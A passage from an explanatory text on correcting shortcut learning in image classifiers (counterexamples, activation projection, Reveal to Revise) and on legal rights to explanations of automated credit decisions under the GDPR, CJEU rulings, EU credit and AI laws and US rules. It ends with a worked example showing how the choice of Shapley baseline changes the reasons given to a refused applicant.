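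These fixes need group labels, whereas an attribution penalty needs marked features. Giving an image one label is usually quicker than outlining the tag in it. The fixes also work for features without a location, such as blur. But they need enough examples in the rare groups. If only five ill patients lack the tag, a balanced set for last-layer retraining has only 20 images, five from each group.

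Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared both kinds of fix under such conditions, with little data and very small rare groups. Methods based on explanations generally did better than Group DRO and last-layer retraining. One of them, RR-ClArC, is an attribution penalty on a hidden layer. It first finds the direction v in which the layer's activations a change when the spurious feature is present, and then penalises the output's sensitivity to that direction. Leaving out the weights for different classes, the penalty is

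(∇ₐf(a) · v)²

This penalty can target a colour cast or another feature that no mask could outline, but it needs labels that show which images have the feature. The most consistent method in the study adds counterfactual images to the training set instead of using a penalty. A teacher first checks whether each altered image really belongs to the new class. Group DRO may have been at a disadvantage because Delzer and Bender applied it to an already trained, biased network instead of using it from the start.

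They also found that choosing settings was unreliable for all the methods, because the validation images contained so few examples from the rare groups.

Some training sets have no examples of a rare group. The skin collection, for example, has no malignant lesion with a patch beside it. Group DRO and last-layer retraining can't be used as designed on such sets, because they need examples from every group. A penalty on marked features can still be used, because the marks supply information that the photographs lack. The developer still needs a few test images that break the pattern, even if she has to make them, because neither the training accuracy nor a clean heat map will show whether the penalty worked.

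## Human corrections and repairs after training

To penalise attributions during training, somebody must already know which features the network should ignore. Explanatory interactive learning lets a person find these features as training goes on, by reading the model's explanations and correcting them. Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, introduced it with a procedure called CAIPI:

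1. Train a classifier on the few examples that already have labels.
2. Pick an unlabelled example, usually one the classifier is unsure about.
3. Show a person the predicted label and a LIME explanation of it.
4. If the label is wrong, she corrects it. If the label is right but the explanation is wrong, she marks the features that should not count.
5. Turn her marks into new training examples, retrain and repeat.

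The new examples, called counterexamples, are copies of the original with the same label but a different value for the marked feature. Suppose she marks the hospital tag in the X-ray of an ill patient. The program adds a copy without the tag, still labelled "ill". The earlier model, with the output w₁ · sign + w₂ · tag, fits the original X-ray whenever the two weights add up to 1. It fits the copy only if w₁ is 1, so to fit both, the tag's weight must be 0, whereas the penalty left it at 0.1. As with painting over the tag, the edit must not leave a new clue.

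Counterexamples work with any kind of model, including ones without gradients. Teso and Kersting tested them on small pictures of clothing with the same kind of misleading corner patch that Ross and colleagues had added to handwritten digits. Test accuracy was 48% without corrections, 82% with one counterexample per training image and 85% with three, about the same as with the gradient penalty. A program that knew the patch's location corrected every training image perfectly, so the test doesn't show whether people would give correct feedback.

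Teso and Kersting also reused the tiny coloured images that fit two rules. Corrections barely affected a linear classifier that tends to spread its weight over many features, but they clearly moved a similar classifier, which favours a few features, towards the chosen rule.

The second step of the loop may also hide the worst faults. A classifier that relies on a tag is likely to assign very high confidence to its predictions on tagged images, so a program that selects uncertain cases for review may never show the user a tagged image.

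People do react to wrong explanations when they know what the model should have learned. Teso and Kersting told 17 students a simple rule for classifying images and showed them a simulated classifier learning it. Without explanations, 35% believed it had learned the rule, compared with 65% when the explanations came to mark the right pixels and 12% when they never did. The dog-breed testers in the earlier experiments had a harder task, because nobody had told most of them what the model should or should not rely on.

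### Sugar beet on agar

In *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020) applied the idea to a plant disease. They photographed discs cut from sugar beet leaves, some healthy and some from plants they had sprayed with a fungus that causes leaf spot. The 2,410 images were hyperspectral, meaning they recorded many wavelengths, including infrared. A network told the two groups apart with 99% balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each group). This was suspicious because only about half of the infected samples had visible spots.

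Grad-CAM maps showed that for infected leaves the network relied on the agar, the nutrient jelly under the leaf discs, even when the spots were clearly visible. The agar reflected light differently under healthy and infected leaves. A plant biologist decided that the background was always a wrong reason for a prediction. The researchers turned this rule into a mask for every image and retrained the network with a penalty on gradients outside the leaf. They applied the penalty at the last convolutional layer instead of at the pixels. The interaction was simulated, because the biologist gave a single instruction instead of marking images over many rounds.

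Balanced accuracy fell to 95% on the ordinary test images, which contained the same clue. Schramowski and colleagues had no images without the clue, so they replaced the background of the test images with a uniform fill.

| Test images | Original network | Corrected network |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 99% | 95% |
| Background replaced by the average background | 81% | 87% |
| Background replaced by the average of the whole image | 50% | 82% |

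The corrected network did better with both fillings, by 6 points with one and 32 with the other. Because the two figures differ so much, neither is a good estimate of how it would do on leaves in a field. The original network may also have made some of its errors because the edited images looked strange.

The same correction failed on ordinary colour images. Schramowski and colleagues tried penalty strengths from 0.1 to 1,000, but the network never fully stopped using the background. The corrected hyperspectral network relied mainly on wavelengths outside the visible range, which colour images don't record. Ruling out a wrong reason works only if the rest of the image contains enough information for the network to use instead.

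### Removing a direction from a finished network

Retraining may be too expensive, or the developer may not have the training data. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, describe a repair called projective class artifact compensation, which leaves the network's weights alone and edits its activations each time it runs. The developer collects some images with the artifact and some without, records their activations at one layer, and trains a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart. The classifier's weights, scaled to length 1, give a direction v that stands for the artifact. The network then replaces the activations h of every image with

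h′ = h − v · vᵀ(h − m)

where m is the average activation of the clean images. The product vᵀ(h − m) measures how far the image lies from that average along v, and the formula subtracts exactly that much.

Suppose a layer has two activations, the first for a disease sign and the second for a hospital tag. The clean average is (2, 1), a tagged X-ray has (3, 5), and v is (0, 1). The X-ray is 4 above the average along v, so subtracting 4v gives h′ = (3, 1). The disease activation stays the same, and the tag activation drops to its clean average.

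Anders and colleagues also propose an augmentative version, which trains the network further after adding the artifact to images of every class, or adding the artifact's direction to their activations. The artifact then no longer predicts any particular class. This version takes longer than the projection, which only filters out the artifact, but the network can learn to use other features.

The researchers tried the projection on a skin lesion classifier that used the coloured patches (plasters) as evidence that a mole was benign. When they added the plaster direction to the activations of all images at one layer, the average probability of the correct class fell from 0.97 to 0.30. The projection brought it back to 0.96.

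This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the test added and removed the same direction and would have worked equally well if v had stood for something other than plasters. Anders and colleagues recognise this, so they computed heat maps for the classifier that had produced v. At a middle layer the maps partly marked the mole, but at a deeper layer they marked the plasters precisely. The best layer depends on the artifact. In their tests on everyday photographs, a fixed outline such as a laptop lid was easier to isolate in an earlier layer, while a mannequin's head, which varies in position and shape, was easier to isolate in a later one.

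### From detection to re-evaluation

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2023), in *Reveal to Revise*, combine detection, correction and testing in one cycle:

1. Reveal: find suspicious behaviour by grouping heat maps, or by looking at the image regions that most strongly drive each hidden unit.
2. Locate: use the affected images to compute a direction for the artifact, then trace it back to the pixels with LRP to get a mask for each image.
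3. Revise: correct the network with an attribution penalty or with class artifact compensation.
4. Re-evaluate: test the network on the original images and on copies with the artifact pasted in, and measure how much relevance still falls on the artifact. Repeat if necessary.

The second step saves the most labour, since nobody has to outline each plaster by hand.

They applied the cycle to 25,331 photographs of skin lesions and 12,611 X-rays of children's hands, from which the network had to estimate bone age. The X-rays contained a subtle shortcut. Radiologists had placed a lead letter "L" beside the hand, and the dataset's makers had scaled all hands to a similar size, so the letter appeared larger beside a small child's hand. Grouping the heat maps did not reveal this shortcut, but inspecting the hidden units did. The researchers also planted a shortcut by writing "Clever Hans" on half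 the X-rays of the youngest children.

The table gives the accuracy of one of their networks, VGG-16, after they retrained its last layers or applied the projection.

| Correction | Plaster pasted in | Original skin images | "L" pasted in | Original X-rays | Text pasted in | Original X-rays, text experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.5% | 80.1% | 62.2% | 78.6% | 13.6% | 80.3% |
| Gradient penalty | 74.4% | 78.0% | 65.7% | 78.5% | 58.5% | 80.7% |
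| Contextual decomposition penalty | 72.3% | 80.2% | 63.9% | 78.7% | 23.4% | 80.8% |
| Projection | 73.0% | 80.3% | 62.6% | 78.7% | 25.0% | 58.8% |
| Augmentation | 73.1% | 78.4% | 64.2% | 78.1% | 64.7% | 81.8% |

Every correction helped with the two real artifacts, but by less than four percentage points. A pasted plaster can cover part of the lesion, which may explain some of the remaining gap. The gradient penalty gave the most consistent results across the networks tested.

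The heat maps were a poor guide to how well a correction had worked. In the text experiment, augmentation raised accuracy on the altered X-rays from 13.6% to 64.7%, but the share of relevance on the text fell only from 57.5% to 47.2%. The gradient penalty reduced that share to 9.0% but raised accuracy less, to 58.5%, so a developer who chose between them by heat map would have picked the less effective correction.

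Pahde and colleagues also ran the cycle three times on the skin images, correcting for marks drawn on the skin, then plasters, then rulers, and keeping each earlier penalty in place. Accuracy on images with a ruler pasted in rose from 68.7% to 71.8%, while accuracy on the original images barely changed (80.1% before, 79.9% after). Repeating the cycle can therefore correct for a spurious feature that nobody had marked at first, such as the rulers that Rieger and colleagues' network continued to use.

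### When the direction contains useful information

In the text experiment, the projection reduced accuracy on the original X-rays from 80.3% to 58.8%, and accuracy on the altered ones was still only 25.0%. The other corrections kept accuracy on the original X-rays above 80%, so the projection probably removed information about bone age along with the text. On two other types of network, it reduced accuracy by only about 0.1 points.

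The two-activation example shows how this can happen. If most tagged X-rays show the disease and most clean ones don't, the classifier that separates them can use the disease sign too, and v might be (0.6, 0.8) instead of (0, 1). The projection then changes the tagged X-ray from (3, 5) to (0.72, 1.96), which removes most of the evidence for the disease but not all of the tag. It also changes an X-ray that has no tag, from (4, 1) to (3.28, 0.04).

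Anders and colleagues met the same problem in a network that classified people's sex from photographs and used shirt collars as evidence for "male". They computed v from photographs of men with and without collars. The direction also captured uncovered ears, which often appeared with collars, so the projection suppressed both. On photographs of women, the projection sometimes left the collar's relevance unchanged or increased it.

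Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024), in *Reactive Model Correction*, measured how accurate such directions are. They added an artifact to clean images, recorded how the activations changed, and compared that change with v using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

| How they computed v | Green box in pictures of birds | Light reflection in skin photographs |
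|---|---|---|
| Weights of a linear classifier, dataset images | 0.04 | 0.33 |
| Weights of a linear classifier, matched pairs | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Pattern method, dataset images | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| Pattern method, matched pairs | 0.82 | 0.62 |

The pattern method estimates the artifact's direction by measuring how the activations vary with the artifact. A classifier's weights also include whatever helps to cancel noise, which is the same problem that suppressor variables cause for attribution scores. Matched pairs of the same image with and without the artifact improve the estimated direction further, but even the best estimate is far from perfect.

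Removing even a perfectly computed direction can do harm if the artifact is a legitimate feature of another class. A hurdle's stripes are a spurious feature for horses, but removing stripes everywhere would make zebras harder to recognise. Bareeva and colleagues therefore apply the projection only when a condition holds, for example when the network predicts "horse" or when a separate classifier detects a hurdle. They report less damage to ordinary predictions on both the birds and the skin photographs, while reliance on the artifacts stayed low. However, an artifact that the detector misses will still affect the prediction. Even when the detector is right, a badly computed direction can remove useful information along with the artifact.

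A developer who can retrain the network can instead use RR-ClArC, the hidden-layer penalty from Delzer and Bender's comparison, which lets the weights adjust.

### Pruning and steering

Developers can use attribution scores to make a network smaller. A developer runs a set of reference images through the network, uses LRP to add up the relevance of each hidden unit, and removes the units with the lowest totals. She then checks the accuracy and, if necessary, retrains what is left. The totals depend on how often each disease appears in the reference images. If a unit carries 30% of a layer's relevance for a disease that appears in 1% of the images, and none in the other images, its average share is only 0.3%. The developer would therefore remove it before a unit that carries 1% in every image, and the network might lose its ability to detect the disease while its overall accuracy hardly changed.

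Developers can repair a network by removing units, as Kauffmann and colleagues did with CLIP. They can also use attribution scores for tokens to steer a language model, as in *GrAInS*.

### The cost of human feedback

The amount of work depends mostly on how many images one correction covers. Marking images one by one is slow, and Schramowski and colleagues call the number of interactions needed an open question. In their study, a biologist's single rule covered all 2,410 images because leaf and background were easy to separate. With *Reveal to Revise*, a person judges groups of images or hidden units, and the program produces the masks.

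*Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) reduces the work of finding affected images. It computes v from a first set of images with the artifact, scores the images labeled clean along that direction to find ones that the first search missed, and then recomputes v from the corrected labels. Correcting the labels also improves v, because unnoticed artifacts in the clean set blur the difference between the two sets.

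*Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) estimates that a crowd worker charges 1.2 cents to label an image and about 3.6 cents to highlight its important region. In its experiments, training with highlighted regions needed at most a third as many images for the same performance, and sometimes only a tenth. The paper concludes that highlighting is worth the money. But if every image needs both a label and a highlighted region, it costs about 4.8 cents, four times as much as a label alone, so highlighting saves money only when it cuts the number of images to less than a quarter. A thousand images with both would cost about $48, while three thousand with only labels would cost $36 and ten thousand would cost $120. These prices are for tasks that anyone can do, and a radiologist's time costs far more.

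Two papers on other kinds of feedback suggest better ways to measure and reduce people's effort. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (2026), a review of how people correct the outlines that a program draws in images, recommends counting the time they spend inspecting an image as well as the corrections they make. Inspection time matters for explanations too, because a person has to study a heat map even when she finds nothing to mark. The method in *Beyond Labels* (2026) chooses each question by how much effort it takes to answer as well as by what the model can learn from it, and it saved time on a task that involved judging the sentiment of words. The method assumes that people's answers don't depend on fatigue or earlier questions, which is doubtful for somebody checking hundreds of heat maps.

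## What the law requires to be explained

Developers can decide how much explanation they need to debug or retrain a model. A lender that refuses applicants often can't choose how much to tell them, because many legal systems give them a right to certain information. The laws described here specify who must explain, which decisions they must explain, and what the person receiving the explanation should be able to understand or do afterwards. They don't prescribe Shapley values or any other method.

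### The text of the GDPR

The GDPR calls the organisation that decides how to use personal data the controller, and the person the data describe the data subject. Four parts of it matter for automated decisions:

- Articles 13 and 14 list what a controller must tell people without being asked. Article 13 covers data that come from the person herself, and Article 14 covers data from elsewhere. If the controller uses automated decision-making, it must give "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the likely consequences for her.
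- Article 15(1)(h) entitles the data subject to the same information on request.
- Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the law authorises, or to which the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the controller must at least let her get a human to intervene, give her point of view and contest the decision.
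- Recital 71, part of the preamble, adds a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached". Recitals help courts interpret a regulation but don't create duties by themselves.

The word "explanation" appears in the recital but not in the binding articles on automated decisions. Scholars started arguing about this before the GDPR applied.

### The dispute over a right to explanation

In *European Union Regulations on Algorithmic Decision-Making and a "Right to Explanation"*, Goodman and Flaxman (2016) wrote that the new law would effectively let people ask for an explanation of an algorithmic decision about them. They saw this as a challenge for the industry and an opportunity for computer scientists.

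In their reply, *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi distinguished explaining how a system works in general from explaining one particular decision. In the small credit model, the lender could give every applicant the general explanation that it considers income, years in the job and missed payments. A specific explanation would give the reasons the refused applicant scored 470.

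They argued that the GDPR guaranteed only the general kind of explanation. Legislators had considered putting a right to explanation in the binding text but left it in the non-binding recital. Articles 13 and 14 require the information when the controller collects or obtains the data, usually before it makes any decision. Article 15 uses the same words, so they argued that it too guaranteed only a general explanation.

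In *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017), Selbst and Powles answered that the information must be meaningful to the data subject, that is, it must help her use her rights, including the right to contest a decision. They also doubted that the two kinds of explanation can be separated, since anyone who knows a system's logic and the applicant's data can work out her result.

That second point is true of the credit model, where the applicant could calculate her 470 by hand. It is much less useful to someone assessed by a network with millions of weights. The argument from purpose is stronger because it holds for any model, and it is close to the one the EU's highest court later adopted.

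### When a score is itself a decision

Often one company calculates a score and another uses it. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) had to rule on whether the first company also makes a decision. The CJEU's interpretations of EU law bind national courts. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) notes that the case was the Court's first opportunity to interpret Article 22.

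A lender had refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency for the data it held on her and asked it to erase some that she said were wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and outlined its method, but it withheld the factors it used and their weights, saying they were trade secrets. It also argued that its clients made the actual decisions. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint, so she went to a Wiesbaden court, which referred the question to the CJEU.

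The CJEU held that calculating a score can be an automated decision under Article 22 if a third party "draws strongly" on it. Article 22 has three conditions, and all were met:

- There must be a decision. The GDPR doesn't define the word, and the Court read it broadly enough to include the calculation of someone's creditworthiness.
- The decision must rest solely on automated processing. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA calculated its scores automatically.
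- It must have legal or similarly significant effects. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks refuse a loan in almost all cases if the score is too low.

The Court was also concerned that there would be a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. The agency would not have to explain its logic to the applicant, and the bank might have to but generally doesn't have the information. In the credit model, a bank that bought the score would know that the applicant got 470 and needed 560, but not why the applicant got that score.

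Besides giving people access to information, the ruling means that if a score counts as a decision, Article 22 prohibits the agency from calculating it unless an exception applies, even if nobody complains. The Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that German law on scoring provided a valid exception, and the CJEU left it to that court to check.

### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

In SCHUFA, the Court established that a credit agency may have to explain its scores, but it did not say what the explanation must contain. It addressed that question on 27 February 2025, in a case about a phone contract.

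A mobile phone operator refused to give a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated check by the agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her as not creditworthy. Austria's data protection authority ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The agency challenged the order, citing trade secrecy, but lost in the Federal Administrative Court in 2019. It had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the court found that this didn't let her understand how the agency had arrived at her score.

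The agency provided nothing more after losing. Vienna's city council, which was responsible for enforcing the judgment, nevertheless decided that the agency had done enough. CK went to court again, this time against the city.

The Vienna court suspected that the information CK had received was false as well as incomplete. The score that the agency had disclosed to her indicated very good credit, yet the operator had been told that she couldn't be trusted with €10 a month. The court appointed an expert, who listed the minimum that the agency should disclose:

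- the personal data behind each factor, such as date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula
- the value that CK received for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value.

The expert also wanted the agency to list the scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's score. The list would have let CK check whether the explanation was true, but it would also have revealed other people's data. The Vienna court asked the CJEU how much of this the GDPR required.

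In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU began with the wording of Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR. Some language versions emphasise that the information must be useful or relevant, and others that it must be important. The Court treated these meanings as complementary. It added that Article 12 requires information to be concise, intelligible and in plain language.

The Court relied most on the purpose of Article 15(1)(h), which it held is mainly to let people give their view of an automated decision and contest it. They can't do that properly without understanding the reasons for the decision. The Court therefore concluded that the article gives the data subject "a genuine right to an explanation" of both how the mechanism works and the result it produced. The recital supported this interpretation, but the right comes from the binding article. The ruling settled the main point of the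 scholarly dispute in favour of Selbst and Powles.

### What the explanation must contain

The controller must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, so that she can understand which of her data the controller used and how. This duty applies even if the model is complicated.

Disclosing the algorithm doesn't satisfy the requirement either. The Court found that neither a bare mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough. Even the credit model's one-line formula would leave many applicants unsure what had gone wrong. The Court also cited official guidelines under which controllers don't necessarily have to disclose the full algorithm, so the formula on the expert's list is not always required.

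The Court suggested that, for profiling like this, the Vienna court could find it clear enough to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. The lender in the credit model could give the applicant such counterfactuals: she would have got the loan with no missed payments, but neither five years in the job nor an income of 50,000 would have been enough by itself.

*Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a legal commentary, says that every controller must provide such information. That goes further than the judgment, which leaves the matter to the national court. The CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), likewise says only that providing it could be appropriate. Controllers can still explain decisions in other ways, including with attribution scores put into plain words, provided that the explanation describes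 what the controller actually did.

The phrase "actually applied" affects the choice of method because an agency that gives a plausible but invented account of its model breaches the duty, however clearly it writes. This requirement resembles faithfulness, although the Court didn't use that term or set a test for it.

The Court was less clear about how CK could check the explanation. It noted that the opening words of Article 15(1) entitle her to see her personal data and check that they are correct. If the agency had withheld her real profile, she was also entitled to see it and to be told why it differed from the score she had received. But the Court didn't hold that she must be able to verify the agency's account of its procedure. She would find it hard to tell whether the agency had misstated the weight it gave her address, even though she could easily spot a wrong date of birth.

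### Trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet had relied on trade secrecy throughout. The Court accepted that the right of access is not absolute and that companies have legitimate secrets, but ruled that a company can't decide by itself that its secrets outweigh this right. If the company believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the data subject may see.

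Austrian law had generally ruled out access wherever it would compromise a business or trade secret. The Court held that EU law does not allow such a rule, because the interests must be weighed in each case. That weighing may still favour the company, but the data subject should normally learn something.

The commentary on credit reference agencies calls this a first step, because consumers still can't demand the protected details directly. Though the commentary doesn't mention it, the procedure also has the advantage that an authority with access to the formula and other people's scores can test whether an explanation is true. The applicant usually can't do this alone.

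### What Austrian authorities and courts did next

Within two weeks, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the credit agencies' trade association. It warned that a general description of scoring would probably not be enough, and that an explanation must deal with the individual's own case. Agencies might have to hand over information they claimed was a trade secret, and could be fined if they failed in their duties.

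The Federal Administrative Court applied the judgment to a different case in May 2025. According to PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions* (2025), a credit agency had denied making automated decisions and claimed that it had no specific scores for the complainant. The proceedings revealed that the agency had sent companies a score of 2.02 and a "traffic light" score of 2, meaning very good creditworthiness. The agency also claimed trade secrecy, but despite the court's repeated requests, it never specified what was secret or submitted it for review. The court gave the agency four weeks to provide a proper explanation.

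In October 2025 the Datenschutzbehörde ordered a credit agency to explain which personal data and statistical principles it used, and how important each input was for the result. This order comes closer to requiring attribution scores than anything in the CJEU's judgment. It was not yet final when the authority described it in its report for 2025.

Austria's highest administrative court has since made explanations harder to get, in a decision of 11 June 2026 (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2026). A mail-order company had looked up a man's credit rating in 2019, and he later asked the credit agency to explain it. The lower court ruled for him because the score generally determined how the agency's clients treated their customers. The agency objected that it shouldn't have to explain a score just because it might have influenced some unspecified decision.

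The Verwaltungsgerichtshof agreed that a mere possibility is not enough, as it had held in December 2025. It annulled the ruling because the lower court hadn't established that anyone had made a concrete decision about the man based on the score, or how such a decision had affected him. Under this test, the complainant with the "very good" scores might not have received an explanation either.

German courts face the same problem of proof. In *Automatisiertes Scoringverfahren stellt keine automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall dar* (2025), the higher regional court OLG Nürnberg also required more than an abstract risk that a score influenced a third party. A few weeks earlier, however, the regional court LG Bayreuth presumed in *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025) that a company that pays for scores relies on them, unless somebody shows otherwise. The Bayreuth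 rule seems fairer, because the lender knows how it used the score and a refused applicant rarely does.

### Consumer credit and the AI Act

Two newer EU laws contain their own rights to an explanation, with different triggers.

| Provision | What triggers it | Who must explain | What they must explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | A solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | The controller, which can be a credit agency | The procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data |
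| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | A creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of personal data | The lender | The assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision |
| AI Act, Article 86 | A significant decision based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, if the person considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights | The deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system | The system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision |

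Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive, (EU) 2023/2225, applies from 20 November 2026 through the national laws that implement it. It gives loan applicants a right to an explanation when the assessment of their creditworthiness "involves" automated processing. Suppose a loan officer looks at an applicant's score of 470, considers the file and refuses the loan herself. Under the GDPR, the lender can argue that the decision wasn't solely automated, and the applicant may have to show that the officer drew strongly on the score. Under the Directive, it is enough that automated processing played a part in the assessment. The applicant can also give their point of view and ask the lender to review both the assessment and the decision.

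The Directive puts the duty on the lender even if the score came from an agency. As the CJEU observed in SCHUFA, a company that receives a score generally doesn't know how the agency calculated it. Lenders that buy scores will therefore need to get enough information from the agency to explain them.

The Directive covers consumer loans of up to €100,000 but not mortgages or loans to businesses. CK would probably still have needed the GDPR, because a phone contract that the customer pays for monthly is normally a service, not a loan.

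Article 86 of the AI Act covers a wider range of decisions, in areas such as employment and education as well as credit. The Act lists scoring individuals' creditworthiness as a high-risk use, except when the purpose is to detect fraud. The right to an explanation applies even if a human takes the final decision. A person refused credit by a lender that only bought a score may still have difficulty getting an explanation, because Article 86 applies to decisions that the deployer of the AI system takes. If the credit agency alone uses the system and the lender alone decides, each could say that the article doesn't apply to it. The CJEU closed a similar gap in SCHUFA.

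Under Article 86(3), the right to an explanation applies only "to the extent" that other EU law doesn't already provide it. For an ordinary consumer loan, most of the explanation should therefore fall under the Consumer Credit Directive, which covers both the assessment and its effect on the decision. Article 86 could still matter for a mortgage, a business loan to a self-employed person, or some part of a decision that the Directive doesn't cover. A court might divide the two rights differently, since their wording doesn't match exactly.

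The date Article 86 takes effect is also open to argument. The AI Act originally set it at 2 August 2026. Amendments in 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk uses such as credit scoring to 2 December 2027. Those duties are in Chapter III, while Article 86 is among the remedies in Chapter IX, so postponing Chapter III doesn't by itself postpone the right to an explanation. But if an applicant relies on Article 86 before December 2027, a lender could argue that a right concerning high-risk systems has no effect until the rules that classify systems as high-risk apply.

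### Proposed changes to the GDPR

The GDPR may also change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, to reword Article 22 from a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions into a list of the conditions under which controllers may make them. The proposal would also make clear that such a decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. A lender could then defend automated refusals more easily, but the applicant would keep her right to contest them.

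Another proposed change would let controllers refuse access requests from people who abuse the GDPR for purposes other than protecting their data. An applicant who wants an explanation to contest a lender's refusal of credit is using the right of access for the purpose the CJEU identified, but the lender might still dispute her motives and delay the answer.

The European Parliament and the member states' governments must both agree to the changes. In December 2025, the Austrian data protection authority expected negotiations to take at least two to three years, because the proposal goes well beyond the technical adjustments that an omnibus law usually makes (Datenschutzbehörde, *Newsletter Nr. 03/25*, 2025). On that estimate, the present Article 22 will stay in force until at least late 2027.

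### The United States and the United Kingdom

US lenders have had to give reasons for refusals since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender generally has 30 days after receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, it must either state the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Telling her that she fell short of the required score isn't enough, even if the lender gives both numbers.

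The duty applies whether a person or a model made the decision, so the European arguments about what counts as solely automated don't arise. But the lender doesn't have to describe its procedure or show how different data would have changed the result. A short list of reasons can satisfy the duty, and many lenders use attribution scores to choose the reasons.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, said in circulars in 2022 and 2023 that lenders can't use a model's complexity as an excuse for failing to give accurate reasons. It also said they can't pick the closest item from the regulation's sample form if it isn't the real reason. The circulars interpret an existing duty, so the Act and Regulation B would still require specific reasons if the Bureau withdrew the circulars.

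Businesses must comply with California's new rules on automated decision-making from 1 January 2027. The rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human judgement in significant decisions, including those about lending, housing and jobs. If a person asks, the business must explain the system's logic and the outcome for that person. However, California's privacy law exempts personal information that falls under the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, which governs how financial institutions handle customers' data. Many bank loan applicants will therefore still depend mainly on the federal duty to state principal reasons.

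The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. Article 22A treats a decision as solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement. Article 22B keeps strict limits on such decisions when they use sensitive data, such as data about health or religion. Other significant automated decisions no longer need to fit one of the old exceptions.

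Article 22C instead requires safeguards. The controller must give the person information about the decision and let her respond to it, contest it and get a human to intervene. Article 22D lets the government add detail by regulation, including on what counts as meaningful human involvement. UK courts may take the Dun & Bradstreet judgment into account when they decide how much information a person needs, but it doesn't bind them.

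## Turning attribution scores into a legal explanation

A refused applicant usually gets a short letter with a few reasons in plain words, and the law leaves lenders largely free to decide how to get from attribution scores to those reasons. Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, describe how US lenders do this. Their study was a joint project of FinRegLab, a non-profit research organisation, and Stanford University. For a lender that uses attribution scores, the process comes to five steps:

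1. Compute the applicant's scores against a baseline. The lender chooses the baseline.
2. Add up the scores of related features, such as mortgage payments that were 30, 60 and 90 days late. The lender decides which features belong together.
3. Set aside the scores that counted in the applicant's favour and rank the others.
4. Match each remaining score to a plain reason, such as "length of employment". The lender writes its own reasons or takes them from the sample list in Regulation B.
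5. Send the top few. US guidance discourages lenders from giving more than four. The lender must also include any decisive rule outside the model, such as a ban on lending to people with a bankruptcy on record.

A computer can do all of this automatically, but only after someone has chosen the baseline, defined the groups and written the list of reasons.

The grouping alone can change the main reason. The applicant in the small credit model has scores of −120 for missed payments, −40 for years in job and −20 for income. If a larger model split the −120 evenly over four kinds of late payment, each would score −30, and without grouping, years in job would come first. Grouping can also hide a problem, because a group with scores of −50 and +45 totals only −5 and may not appear in the letter.

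### How the baseline decides the reasons

US guidance lets lenders compare a refused applicant with people who scored at or slightly above the pass mark, or with the average for all applicants. Lenders can also use another method that gives similar results. The choice of comparison can change the reasons listed in the refusal letter.

Suppose the lender replaces the credit model's usual baseline with someone who earns 40,000, has been in the job for ten years and has missed one payment. That person scores 620, which is 150 points more than the applicant, so the attributions must sum to −150. The applicant's nine fewer years in the job take 90 points off her score, whatever order the features change in. Her lower income takes off 10 points if it changes before the missed payments and nothing if it changes after them, so its Shapley value is −5. The extra missed payment takes off 60 points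 at an income of 40,000 and 50 at 30,000, so its Shapley value is −55.

The table adds two baselines that score exactly 560, the lowest score that the lender approves.

| Baseline | Baseline's score | Income | Years in job | Missed payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earns 50,000, five years in job, none missed | 650 | −20 | −40 | −120 |
| Earns 40,000, ten years in job, one missed | 620 | −5 | −90 | −55 |
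| Earns 30,000, new to job, none missed | 560 | 0 | +10 | −100 |
| Earns 30,000, ten years in job, two missed | 560 | 0 | −90 | 0 |

All four rows are arithmetically correct and describe the same applicant, model and decision, but the main reason is missed payments in two rows and years in job in the other two.

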